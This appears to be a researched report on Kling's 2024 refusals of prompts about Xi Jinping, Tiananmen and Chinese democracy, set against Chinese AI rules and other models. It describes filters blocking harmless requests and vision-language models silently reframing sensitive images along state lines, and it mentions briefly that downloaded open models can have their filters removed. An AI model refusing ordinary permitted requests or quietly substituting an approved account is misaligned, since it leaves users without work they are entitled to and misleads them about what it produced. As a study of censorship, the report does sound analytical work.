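# Kling's refusal of politically sensitive video prompts in 2024

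## What Kling refused in July 2024

Kling is a text-to-video model, an AI model that generates a video clip from a written prompt. Kuaishou, a Beijing company, developed Kling and runs it on its servers, and users reach it through a website or an app. Kuaishou's main business is a short-video platform that competes in China with Douyin, the sister app of TikTok. Yang (2024), in MIT Technology Review's China newsletter, put the platform's active users at more than 600 million.

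Kuaishou opened Kling to users worldwide on 24 July 2024. The technology site TechCrunch reported the same week that the service returned errors for prompts about democracy in China, President Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square protests. The Chinese army killed many people when it put down those protests in Beijing in June 1989, and Chinese platforms have long censored the subject. Such an error is a refusal in the broad sense, because the service withholds the requested output, even if it gives no reason.

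### From a Chinese phone number to an email address

Interest in text-to-video models rose sharply in February 2024, when the American company OpenAI announced Sora. According to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, the model could turn a brief prompt or a still image into up to a minute of realistic video. OpenAI published selected clips but did not open Sora to the public, and Chinese companies meanwhile released rival models. Kuaishou unveiled Kling on 6 June. According to Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024), ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, and the start-up Shengshu already had models of their own.

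At first only people with a Chinese phone number could use Kling. TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) described an invitation test inside Kuaiying, Kuaishou's video-editing app, and Kuaishou (2024) announced the test internationally in an English press release on 10 June. Yang downloaded the app, registered with a Chinese number, joined a waitlist and filled in a further form. The resulting clips ran for five seconds at 720p, compared with the advertised two minutes at 1080p, and each took around three minutes to generate. At that stage Kling also could not process prompts written entirely in English.

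Demand was still high. TechNode reported from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that by early July more than 500,000 people had applied and Kling had produced 7 million videos. By then, posts in English on X were explaining to people outside China how to apply.

When Kling opened in July, users could sign up with an email address instead of a phone number. Digital Trends' *This new AI video generator just completely outdid Sora* (2024) reported that new users got 66 free credits a day, enough for six clips at 10 credits each. A clip lasted five seconds, and users could extend it by 4.5 seconds at a time. Generating a clip could take 15 minutes or more, and the email with the verification code was also slow to arrive. Digital Trends could not tell whether weak infrastructure or a rush of new users caused the delays.

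### The three prompts

TechCrunch ran the test, and two other outlets describe it. Digital Trends quotes one prompt as "Chinese President Xi Jinping walking down the street". The other two named democracy in China and the Tiananmen Square protests. All three produced an error message that did not specify a cause. Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* lists the same subjects and outcome, but shortens the Xi prompt to his title and name. Digital Trends adds that Kling could still animate images of the same subjects.

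The words that Digital Watch leaves out matter. A president walking down a street is a harmless scene, and the prompt contains no criticism, ridicule or event that the Chinese government would rather forget, yet it still failed. "Democracy in China" is also neutral on its face, and a user might have wanted a clip praising the country's political system. The subject alone seems to have triggered the errors, whether or not the request was hostile to the government.

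Both outlets connect the refusals to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, which was then reviewing AI models for their political content. Digital Watch calls government pressure the likely cause. That is a reasonable inference about motive, but the error messages included no explanation that would confirm it.

### Where a provider can restrict a video

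Yang describes Kling as a combination of a diffusion model and a transformer, the same general design as Sora. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to existing videos and adjusting the model until it can predict that noise and so remove it. When a user submits a prompt, the service converts the words into numbers, then starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. The numbers guide each step, so that a scene matching the words gradually appears. The transformer relates different regions and moments of the clip to each other, which keeps a horse's legs consistent from one frame to the next. In image-to-video mode, the model animates a still picture supplied by the user, and the picture also guides the process.

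A provider can intervene at four points in this chain, and each would leave a different trace.

The earliest point at which developers could block a subject is the training data. If they remove all footage of a person or an event, the model never learns how to depict them. Kuaishou told Yang that it trained Kling on "publicly available data from the global internet" and gave no further detail. But missing footage would not normally produce an error. A model trained without footage of Xi Jinping would still generate a clip from the prompt, presumably of some other man on a street.

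Developers can also change the model itself through further training. The clearest evidence of this for political subjects comes from language models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites research that traced censorship in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to the model's weights (the parameters set by training) and not only to DeepSeek's API (the interface through which other software calls the model). Censorship in the weights remains when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. A diffusion model outputs only images and can't decline in words as a language model can, so such training would more likely produce a clip that avoids or distorts the subject.

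The third point is the prompt filter, which checks the user's text and can block a request before the model generates anything. The filter can be a list of forbidden words, a second AI model that classifies the text, or both. Tencent Cloud's *Content security*, the documentation for a Chinese platform on which businesses build AI applications, describes a filter that combines a "moderation model" with keywords and checks both what users enter and what the AI returns. Checking text takes little computation, and it saves the provider from generating a video that it would then have to withhold.

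The provider can check the finished video last, which takes more work because it has to inspect pictures. Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal async moderation API integration guide* describes a commercial service that captures frames from AI-generated videos, checks them and charges by the number of frames.

### Why the errors pointed to a prompt filter

Digital Watch states that the censorship took place "at the prompt level", which would mean that Kling screened the text of requests. The reported behaviour fits that explanation better than the alternatives. Missing training data or a retrained model would probably have led to a wrong or evasive clip, but users got an error and no clip. A check on finished videos could have caused such an error. However, if it had recognised the forbidden subjects on screen, it should also have blocked the animated images, which Digital Trends reports Kling produced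 without trouble.

The argument is good but not conclusive, because Kling might have had an output check that caught some clips and missed others. Response times would have helped settle this. A text filter can respond within seconds, but a check on the finished video has to wait until the video is generated, which could take a quarter of an hour that day. Neither outlet reported how long the errors took to appear.

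An error message alone rarely shows whether the prompt or the output was blocked. Kimi's *Error codes*, the documentation for the language models of the Chinese company Moonshot, lists a single content-filter error for both cases. Google's video tools have the same ambiguity. In *Content Filtered*, on Google's developer forum, a reply to RO_DION's question about a failed video explains that the message can refer to the prompt or to the model's potential output. OpenAI, by contrast, gives developers one result for the input and another for the output, according to its *Moderation* documentation.

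Kuaishou's developer documentation, in a copy from spring 2026, does list a content-policy error, code 1301 ("Trigger the content security policy of the platform"), and advises developers to check and change the input, then resend the request. Server faults, maintenance and backlogs have separate codes. A task that Kling accepts can also fail later, and the documentation gives "the content risk control of the platform" as one possible reason. Kuaishou can therefore block a request on arrival or later, and can tell the developer that content was the problem.

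It is harder to tell how far this applies to July 2024, because the documentation is for the API, while TechCrunch tested the service for ordinary users, and the copy covers models that Kuaishou released long afterwards. The sample responses carry a timestamp that converts to 4 August 2024, eleven days after the worldwide opening, which suggests that parts of the documentation are older. Kuaishou may well have applied a content policy of this kind from the start, but the timestamp is weak evidence of that.

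### How strong the evidence is

Three prompts are a very small test, and the published reports do not mention how often TechCrunch tried each one, in which language, or whether it used more than one account. Repeated attempts would have helped because the service was visibly overloaded that day, and overloaded services also tend to return nonspecific errors. If, hypothetically, half of all requests had been failing at random, three single attempts would all have failed one time in eight. The subject of the prompts is a more likely cause of the errors, especially as other users were posting successful clips at the same time, but the published details do not rule out chance.

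A more serious gap is that neither Digital Trends nor Digital Watch mentions a comparison prompt, such as the American president walking down a street or a protest in another country. Without one, the Xi refusal could reflect a general rule against depicting real politicians, and the Tiananmen refusal could reflect a rule against scenes of unrest. "Democracy in China" is the hardest of the three to explain this way, since it names no person and describes no violence. It is the best evidence that the filter concerned Chinese politics in particular, but it is only one prompt. The Decoder's *Video-01 AI video generator from MiniMax is the latest Sora challenger* does report tests with foreign leaders on a generator from MiniMax, another Chinese company, which produced clips of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

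Later studies of language models used fuller tests. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 in Mandarin through the company's API, along with 20 harmless topics as a baseline. In some cases the API returned only the error "Content Exists Risk". Kling's users saw a very similar message, but it did not mention content.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, compares each model's compliance on claims critical of China with its compliance on other political prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of the benign prompts and 83% of the China-critical ones, so a tester who looked only at its refusals might have wrongly suspected censorship. Compliance by Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell by 64 points on the China-critical claims, and Moonshot's API blocked 55 of those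 200 prompts before the model could answer. With only three prompts and no baseline for Kling, nobody can tell whether it refuses China-critical prompts more often than other political ones, or whether the model or a separate filter blocks them.

The number of articles about the episode also adds little evidence. Digital Trends relays TechCrunch's findings, and Digital Watch repeats the same three subjects without describing any test of its own, so the three reports count as one observation. Yang's trial was independent, but it took place in June on the version for users in China, and the published prompts were about Tokyo streets, a cat, an astronaut on a horse and the future of short video.

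The only other known test of a political prompt is in PiAPI's *Kling AI Censorship Explained (2025)*, which compares several video generators on satirical material, including a prompt with a cameo by Trump. It reports that Kling refused to generate results, while two competing models, Luma Dream Machine and Wan, produced videos. PiAPI sells access to competing models, so it had an incentive to publish a result unflattering to Kling. If Kling refused because of Trump, that would weaken the assumption that the filter protects only Chinese leaders, but the refusal alone does not show which part of the prompt caused it.

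Kuaishou has not commented on the July errors, as far as public sources show. Neither account of the test quotes the company, although it had answered Yang's question about training data a month earlier. It is therefore unclear whether Kuaishou chose these restrictions for its new foreign users or left its domestic filter on when it opened the service to them.

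## Chinese rules on what generative AI may produce

When Kling opened in July 2024, the main Chinese rules on what such a service could produce were in two documents. The Interim Measures set legal duties for generative AI services in mainland China, and TC260-003, a technical document, turned those duties into keyword lists, test questions and pass marks. Neither mentions Xi Jinping or the 1989 protests, so companies have to decide which prompts the prohibitions cover.

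### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values. They must not produce content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The article also addresses discrimination, intellectual property and people's rights in their own image and reputation.

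Some of these prohibitions are fairly definite, but "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any unflattering scene, and the Interim Measures contain no test for it. The provider bears the risk of misjudging a scene, because Article 9 gives it the responsibilities of a content producer. It cannot claim to be a neutral host if its model generates a forbidden scene at a user's request. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, for example by suspending them.

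Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a guide for companies by the lawyers 王 and 杨, quotes the CAC's definition of that phrase, which includes short video, live streaming and forums. It advises companies to read the definition broadly, since any service that provides information to the public might qualify. A video generator from a short-video company would be hard to exclude. Large models go through a separate filing. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, guidance from the Guangzhou city government's 广州市工业和信息化局, the provincial internet office passes the application to the national CAC, which publishes the filing numbers of the models it accepts. Beijing had more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's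 *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

Kling also fell under an older regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's (国家互联网信息办公室) *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), usually called the Deep Synthesis Provisions in English. These rules have applied since January 2023 to services in mainland China that synthesise images, sound or video.

### Which of Kling's users the rules cover

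Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China, which here excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. It exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

Kuaishou's Chinese-language announcement of the opening, 快手 (2024), describes two websites, one in Chinese and one in English. The Chinese site clearly fell within Article 2, but the English site's status is less clear. The article's first sentence concerns services, which suggests that each service counts separately and that a site for foreigners lies outside the rules, at least if people in the mainland cannot use it. However, the exemption concerns organisations that have not served the mainland public, and Kuaishou had served it since June, which suggests that the English site was covered too. The first reading seems more natural, because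 otherwise a company's whole foreign business would come under the Interim Measures as soon as it launched one product at home.

On that reading, nothing in the Interim Measures obliged Kuaishou to refuse political prompts from users abroad. Some domestic duties could still affect those users. The announcement covers both the launch of the two sites and an upgrade to Kling's base model, so the sites probably shared that model, and any restriction built into its training would apply on both. But Kuaishou could have set the prompt filter differently for each site.

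### From broad duties to pass marks

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) on 29 February 2024. The figures below come from the English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies assess their own services against the requirements, or pay someone else to do so, and submit the assessment report when they file with the regulator.

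An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains eight violations of core socialist values, mostly repeated from Article 4, including a catch-all for anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The remaining 14 risks concern commercial violations, the rights of other people, and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine.

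Companies check their training data first. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy". They then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and 96% of these must be free of the listed risks. They also check at least a tenth of all the data with software, and 98% of that sample must be free of the same risks.

Companies should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. Each of the eight political and related risks in the first group should have at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so companies choose how to distribute the other 7,500. They must check what users enter, using keywords, classification models and other means. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must take measures such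 as suspending that user's service.

Companies also write banks of test questions and update them every month. They use the questions to check what the model generates and how often it refuses.

| Test | Size and coverage of the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | At least 2,000, on all 31 risks | At least 1,000 for each method of checking | At least 90% of outputs free of the risks |
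| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, on the 17 risks in the first two groups | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, on subjects including China's system, history, culture and heroic martyrs | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The three methods for checking generated content are human review, keywords and a classification model, and at least 90% of the output must pass under each. The last row of the table limits refusals so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything. It may refuse at most 15 out of 300 sampled questions that it should answer.

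Only some of these numbers are binding. TC260 distinguishes "shall" from "should", and a company that misses a "should" provision can still receive a full pass. The translation uses "should" for the size of the keyword library and "shall" for the pass marks. Failing a "shall" provision does not automatically keep a service off the market. The company records that it meets the requirements only in part and explains why, and the regulator decides.

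### A prompt about 1989

Under TC260-003, companies may not train generative AI on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. This would exclude much of the footage of the Tiananmen Square protests, which affects how a video generator handles a request from a user in China for a clip of them.

The company also has to decide whether to include the protests in its keyword library. It could list them under harm to the image of the state, undermining social stability, or the catch-all for other prohibited content. A library of 10,000 entries would almost certainly include them, and the input check would then flag a prompt that mentions them. TC260-003 requires a refusal only if the request is "obviously extreme" or obviously induces illegal or unhealthy content, and every other question "shall be answered normally". A keyword match can't show which kind of request the prompt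 is, but refusing is the simplest response.

The test for generated content also favours refusing, because an output passes if it contains none of the listed risks, and an error message contains none. The refusal tests use one bank of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. Questions about 1989 could go in the first as a political risk or in the second as Chinese history. The company writes both banks, so it can put 1989 in the first and fill the second with questions about the Great Wall and the Tang dynasty.

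TC260-003 provides a weaker basis for refusing the other two subjects that Kling refused. It lists China's political system among the subjects on which a model should answer, so a blanket refusal of "democracy in China" is hard to derive from it. The most plausible basis in the text for refusing the Xi prompt is a nonpolitical rule against using a person's likeness without permission, which is one of the 31 risks and would apply equally to other real people.

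TC260-003 includes video in its definition of generative AI services, but it was plainly written with chatbots in mind. Its tests consist of questions and answers, and companies must check user input "during all conversations" to guide the model towards positive content. A video generator cannot reply in words to a question about 1989 with an approved account, as a chatbot can. Keyword checks on outputs are of little use for clips without speech or captions. Human review does work, and a reviewer could watch 1,000 five-second clips in under an hour and a half.

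An exception for specialised models might matter more. If a model is built for a specific field, the company may leave irrelevant subjects out of the questions the model should answer, but should then include them in the questions it should refuse. If Kuaishou had classed Kling as a specialised tool for creative video and treated the political system as irrelevant, this clause would have supported refusing "democracy in China". But "specific field" more likely means something like law or medicine, and there is no evidence that Kuaishou made this argument.

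### The CAC's reviews of models

A week before Kling's worldwide opening, the Financial Times reported that the CAC was testing companies' language models itself. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes the report at length in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The CAC had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and other companies to take part in a review. Officials asked the models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi. NBC Chicago adds that local CAC officials ran the tests and that the review included small start-ups.

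The newspaper did not name Kuaishou in the list that Language Log quotes. The list was not exhaustive, so Kuaishou may also have gone through a review, but the report concerned language models and is not evidence that the CAC tested Kling.

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a CAC team audited the company at its office. The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, asked its peers, and passed on the second attempt. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said, adding that the whole process took months. A company that is unsure what the auditors will reject learns to be very cautious.

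The regulator also seems to ask for more than TC260-003 requires. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum. They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline, compared with a written minimum of 500. About half of these questions concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

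The limit on refusals in TC260-003 applies only to a bank of questions that a model should answer. A model can therefore refuse every question about 1989 and still pass, provided the company keeps those questions out of the bank. The Financial Times summarised the limit more broadly, as 5% of the questions put to a model.

### Requirements and caution

Chinese companies must screen prompts, refuse requests that plainly seek prohibited content, and take responsibility for what their models generate. The rules do not require them to refuse every request on a given subject. Of Kling's three refusals, the one about Tiananmen comes closest to being legally required, though that still depends on how the company interprets "social stability" or "the image of the state". The refusals about Xi and democracy look more like restrictions the company added itself.

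Companies have good commercial reasons for such additions. A needless refusal disappoints one user, but a video mocking Xi could lead regulators to suspend the service, which Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows in serious cases. If a company carries out its own safety assessment, senior managers, including its legal representative, also have to sign it. Victor Mair, who wrote the Language Log post, calls rejecting every question that touches on Xi the safest policy and says some companies have adopted it. He gives no source for this, but it is consistent with the refusal of a harmless street scene.

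Cleaning the training data is a poor substitute for a filter, because blocking a word in a prompt is far easier than finding every related scene in a huge collection of videos. Davies recounts in *Communist AI?* that engineers told the Financial Times the data rules were harder to meet because most language models learn largely from English-language material. Kuaishou probably faced a similar problem, since it had drawn Kling's training data from the global internet.

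Still, an outsider cannot clearly tell whether a company is being cautious or following orders. The CAC's demand for far larger question banks shows that companies receive unpublished instructions, and a blanket ban on Xi could be one of them. Companies may also do less than the published rules require. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) questions how closely they will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

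### Changes since 2024

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that builds on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published its full text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies have reason to follow it because it supports the filing process. Beijing Kuaishou Technology helped draft it but is not listed among the drafters of TC260-003.

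The 31 risks and the pass marks of 90%, 95% and 5% are nearly the same as before. The 90% mark is in the main text, while the two refusal marks and the minimum sizes of the banks are now in an appendix of reference methods. Companies must also set and announce their own threshold for suspending users, instead of using the fixed limit of three in a row or five in a day.

The important change for video generators is that test banks should now cover every kind of content a service generates, including images and video, and every language it supports. TC260-003 had no such instruction for its test questions, so a company could have tested a video service mainly with Chinese text. Under the new standard, a company whose video generator accepts English prompts in China should also test video generation with English prompts.

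The new definition of a generative AI service also omits the words "within the People's Republic of China". This omission probably does not extend the rules to services for foreigners, though the definition read alone could cover them, because a recommended standard cannot widen the regulation it supports, and Article 2 still refers to the mainland public.

In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace Chinese AI regulation up to the 2026 measures on human-like interactive services and consider the system largely complete. Those measures concern AI that imitates a person in conversation, a different product from a video generator. There is no known 2026 amendment to Article 4's list of prohibited political content.

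Authorities have continued to enforce these rules. In three months, they removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). But some officials hesitate to regulate too heavily because they fear China will fall behind in AI.

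## How other image and video systems handle the same subjects

Chinese companies blocked political prompts in image generators before the Interim Measures existed. The best-documented case is ERNIE-ViLG, a text-to-image model from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu released a demo in late August 2022, first on its own platform and then on Hugging Face, a site where developers worldwide share AI models. The model's political filter therefore applied to foreign users too, as Kling's did two years later.

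### The words ERNIE-ViLG blocked

MIT Technology Review's *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022) describes a test of Chinese words on the demo of Baidu's image AI. The names of Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong failed, as did "Tiananmen Square", "revolution" and "climb walls", a metaphor for using a VPN in China. "Democracy" and "government" worked on their own, but "democracy Middle East" and "British government" failed. The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* adds that prompts containing the Chinese flag could also fail.

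Baidu's filter checked the text, as its first error message showed: "Sensitive words found. Please enter again." By 12 September Baidu had replaced this with a vaguer notice that the content did not meet "relevant rules". Users could still tell from the new notice that their request was the problem, whereas Kling's error in July 2024 could have indicated a server fault.

Baidu's filter also blocked a prompt about the British government. If Kuaishou used a similar filter, Kling might have refused "democracy in France" as well. This makes it harder to interpret Kling's refusal of "democracy in China", which was the best evidence that Kuaishou's filter concerned Chinese politics in particular.

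In its image generator ERNIE-ViLG, Baidu also blocked the name of its founder, Robin Li, which is hard to explain by any political rule. According to MIT Technology Review, Chinese social media companies usually build their lists of sensitive words from government instructions and their own decisions, so the lists differ between companies. Baidu had no published moderation policy for ERNIE-ViLG and declined to comment, so outsiders can only guess which words came from the government.

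The Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect only in January 2023, so Baidu was probably following practices from older internet censorship. Kuaishou had run a large video platform for years before it built Kling, and presumably had its own lists of blocked words to use.

### When users run the model themselves

Magi-1, a video model from the Chinese company Sand AI, is available as a hosted service and as an open-weight model. Sand AI released the weights on 21 April 2025, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1* (2025), and the model can start from text, a still picture or an existing video. The company's technical paper, *MAGI-1* (2025), explains that the model generates a clip in chunks of a fixed number of frames, predicting them one after another.

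According to a news report that month, Sand AI's hosted service blocked some politically sensitive images that users uploaded. The claim goes back to that one report, so it is weaker evidence than the ERNIE-ViLG test. If the report is right, Sand AI's service must have inspected the images themselves, unlike Kuaishou's Kling, which refused text prompts on sensitive subjects but animated pictures of them.

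A hosted service can use a separate program to reject a picture before the video model receives it, because every upload goes to the company's servers first. Someone who downloads Magi-1 and runs it on their own machine bypasses those servers. Sand AI could include a filter in the published code, but a user with some technical skill could remove it, leaving only restrictions from training. A picture that the company's website rejects could therefore work on a private computer.

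Few people may be able to use that freedom. Sand AI released a successor on 5 August 2026. ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026) describes it as a 114-billion-parameter model that produces ten-second videos with sound. Its weights are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the files total roughly 307 GB, according to the model's page, *MAGI-2 preview*. That is far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory, so most people will probably still use such models through a service hosted by Sand AI or another company.

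No known published test has run a Chinese open-weight video model locally on prompts about Xi, the 1989 protests or democracy in China. The nearest evidence is 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*, which reports that hobbyists took about 24 hours to start using Alibaba's Wan 2.1 to make pornography. The Interim Measures also prohibit obscene content, so people can use a Chinese company's open model to make videos that the company could not lawfully offer in China.

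Results might differ for political subjects, because a developer could have removed footage of the 1989 protests from the training data more thoroughly than it removed nudity.

### From refusal to reframing

The best evidence on political restrictions in downloadable (open-weight) models that handle pictures comes from an August 2026 audit, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. It covers nine vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in words. Seven come from Chinese developers, and the other two are Meta's Llama 3.2 and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral.

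The researchers collected 200 images on ten politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and protest movements, and asked each model in Chinese and English to describe them. They also tested 52 subjects both by picture and by name, and showed the models 14 well-known images in altered versions, down to a silhouette. They ran each test three times, for a total of 21,708 trials. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200.

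The judges recorded refusal separately from reframing, which means answering with an account that follows the state's line, such as describing a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". Claude judged that the models refused in 4.1% of trials and reframed in 10.9%.

| Models and prompt language | Reframed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, Chinese prompts | 18.7% | 4.1% |
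| Chinese models, English prompts | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Other models, Chinese prompts | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Other models, English prompts | 1.6% | 3.6% |

Every model reframed more often in Chinese than in English. The difference between Chinese models and the others is less certain. Chinese models reframed about three times as often by Claude's judgements and 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's, but with so few models the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in percentage points was wider on highly sensitive images, as censorship would predict. Chinese models reframed in 18.4% of trials on those images and the others in 5.9%, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% on milder images. A general difference in ability would not obviously produce that pattern.

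The absolute rates are probably too low, because both judges missed more than half of the reframing that a majority of the human experts identified. But the experts often disagreed with each other about reframing, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

The audit also compared four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reframing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusal fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6% in the newest model. The newer models answered more often, but more of their answers followed the official account. The generations also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so the audit does not establish that a decision by Alibaba caused the change.

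These percentages do not apply to Kling, because the audited models describe pictures rather than generate them. The models refused in 25.0% of trials when the researchers named a subject in text, compared with 1.4% when they showed a picture of it. Kling also refused subjects named in text but accepted pictures of them. The causes may differ, since a vision-language model may fail to recognise the person in a photograph, while a text-only filter never examines the picture.

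The distinction between refusal and reframing is more useful for video. A generator could answer a prompt about tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 with a cheerful parade and show no error. This could happen because of how the developer trained the model, or because the service uses a language model to expand short prompts and that model changes the scene. Nobody is known to have documented either in Kling. But a tester who only counted errors would miss the substitution, so a fall in Kling's refusals would not prove that Kuaishou had relaxed its restrictions. The tester would have to compare the clips with the prompts.

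A design tool outside China has already silently replaced a word in users' designs. OECD's *Canva AI Tool Replaces 'Palestine' with 'Ukraine' in User Designs, Prompting Apology* (2026) records that Canva's Magic Layers changed "Palestine" to "Ukraine" but left "Gaza" alone. Canva apologised and fixed what appears to have been a malfunction. Users could spot the change because they knew what they had written, but the wrong vehicles or banners in a generated crowd scene would be much harder to notice.

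### A comparison of language models

Researchers have studied refusals more carefully in language models than in video generators, and the most useful work for judging Kling compares Chinese systems with others on identical questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

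Two checks make it harder to attribute the gap in refusal rates to ordinary differences between the models. The gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious in general. Switching from Chinese to English also changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, so Chinese-language training data cannot explain the whole gap.

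Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its low rate. The study makes political filtering by Kling's developer, Kuaishou, unsurprising, but its results are not enough to predict how strict that filtering would be, since refusal rates differed sixfold among the four Chinese models.

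Using English may not help foreign users of Chinese models, either. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on ten prompts about Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and only one in English, the opposite of the language effect in the vision-language audit. The test is very small, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, required answers to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko wrote the Chinese prompts in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, while the audit used the mainland's simplified characters, which might explain some of the difference.

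### Political limits outside China

Midjourney, an image generator from a San Francisco company, banned pictures of Xi Jinping in 2022, two years before Kling opened. The ban gives some support to the argument that every provider restricts political images and that Kling's refusals were ordinary caution.

PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) compares Midjourney's responses to the same prompt about two leaders, a comparison missing from published accounts of the Kling test. PetaPixel asked for a photorealistic portrait of Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters and got one. When the prompt named Xi instead, Midjourney returned a message saying that the phrase "President Xi" was banned and that anyone who evaded the filter could lose access. Xi was the only world leader whose likeness Midjourney blocked.

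Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, explained the ban: "We just want to minimize drama." He cited no law, but argued that political satire was unacceptable in China and that allowing it could eventually endanger people there who used the service. According to Techdirt, Midjourney also restricted some other terms, including "Afghanistan", and Holz would not publish the list.

Midjourney banned depictions of Xi as a business decision, in deference to Chinese political taboos, so a refusal to depict him is not by itself evidence that Chinese law applies to a service. The Chinese-Australian cartoonist Badiucao, an early tester of ERNIE-ViLG, told MIT Technology Review that moderation based on shared moral standards differs from a ban that a government imposes. Midjourney's ban fits neither description well, since the company chose it because it anticipated a foreign government's reaction.

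In March 2024 Midjourney also began blocking images of Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the American presidential election. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024), the Associated Press asked for an image of the two men shaking hands on a beach and received a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, then an abuse alert when it tried again. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes Holz as saying, "I don't really care about political speech."

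Midjourney's election block often failed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Midjourney AI produces misleading images of Biden and Trump* reports that Midjourney failed to prevent misleading images in half of the tests involving the two candidates. Across all the politicians tested, Midjourney failed 40% of the time, compared with 3.3% for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had a broader rule against the faces of public figures, and unlike Baidu, OpenAI published an explanation of its moderation policy. Strict filters can also be unrelated to politics. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes users constantly getting violation errors on OpenAI's later video app, about a week after it launched with widespread copyright infringement.

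However, several video generators lacked such limits. In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested video generators on prompts meant to produce unsafe or sensitive content. GPT-4 and human volunteers both judged the clips. The researchers found no specific check for public figures in Pika, Runway's Gen-2, Stable Video Diffusion or Open-Sora. The volunteers judged that between 82.5% and 100% of the clips in the public-figure category depicted public figures without authorisation.

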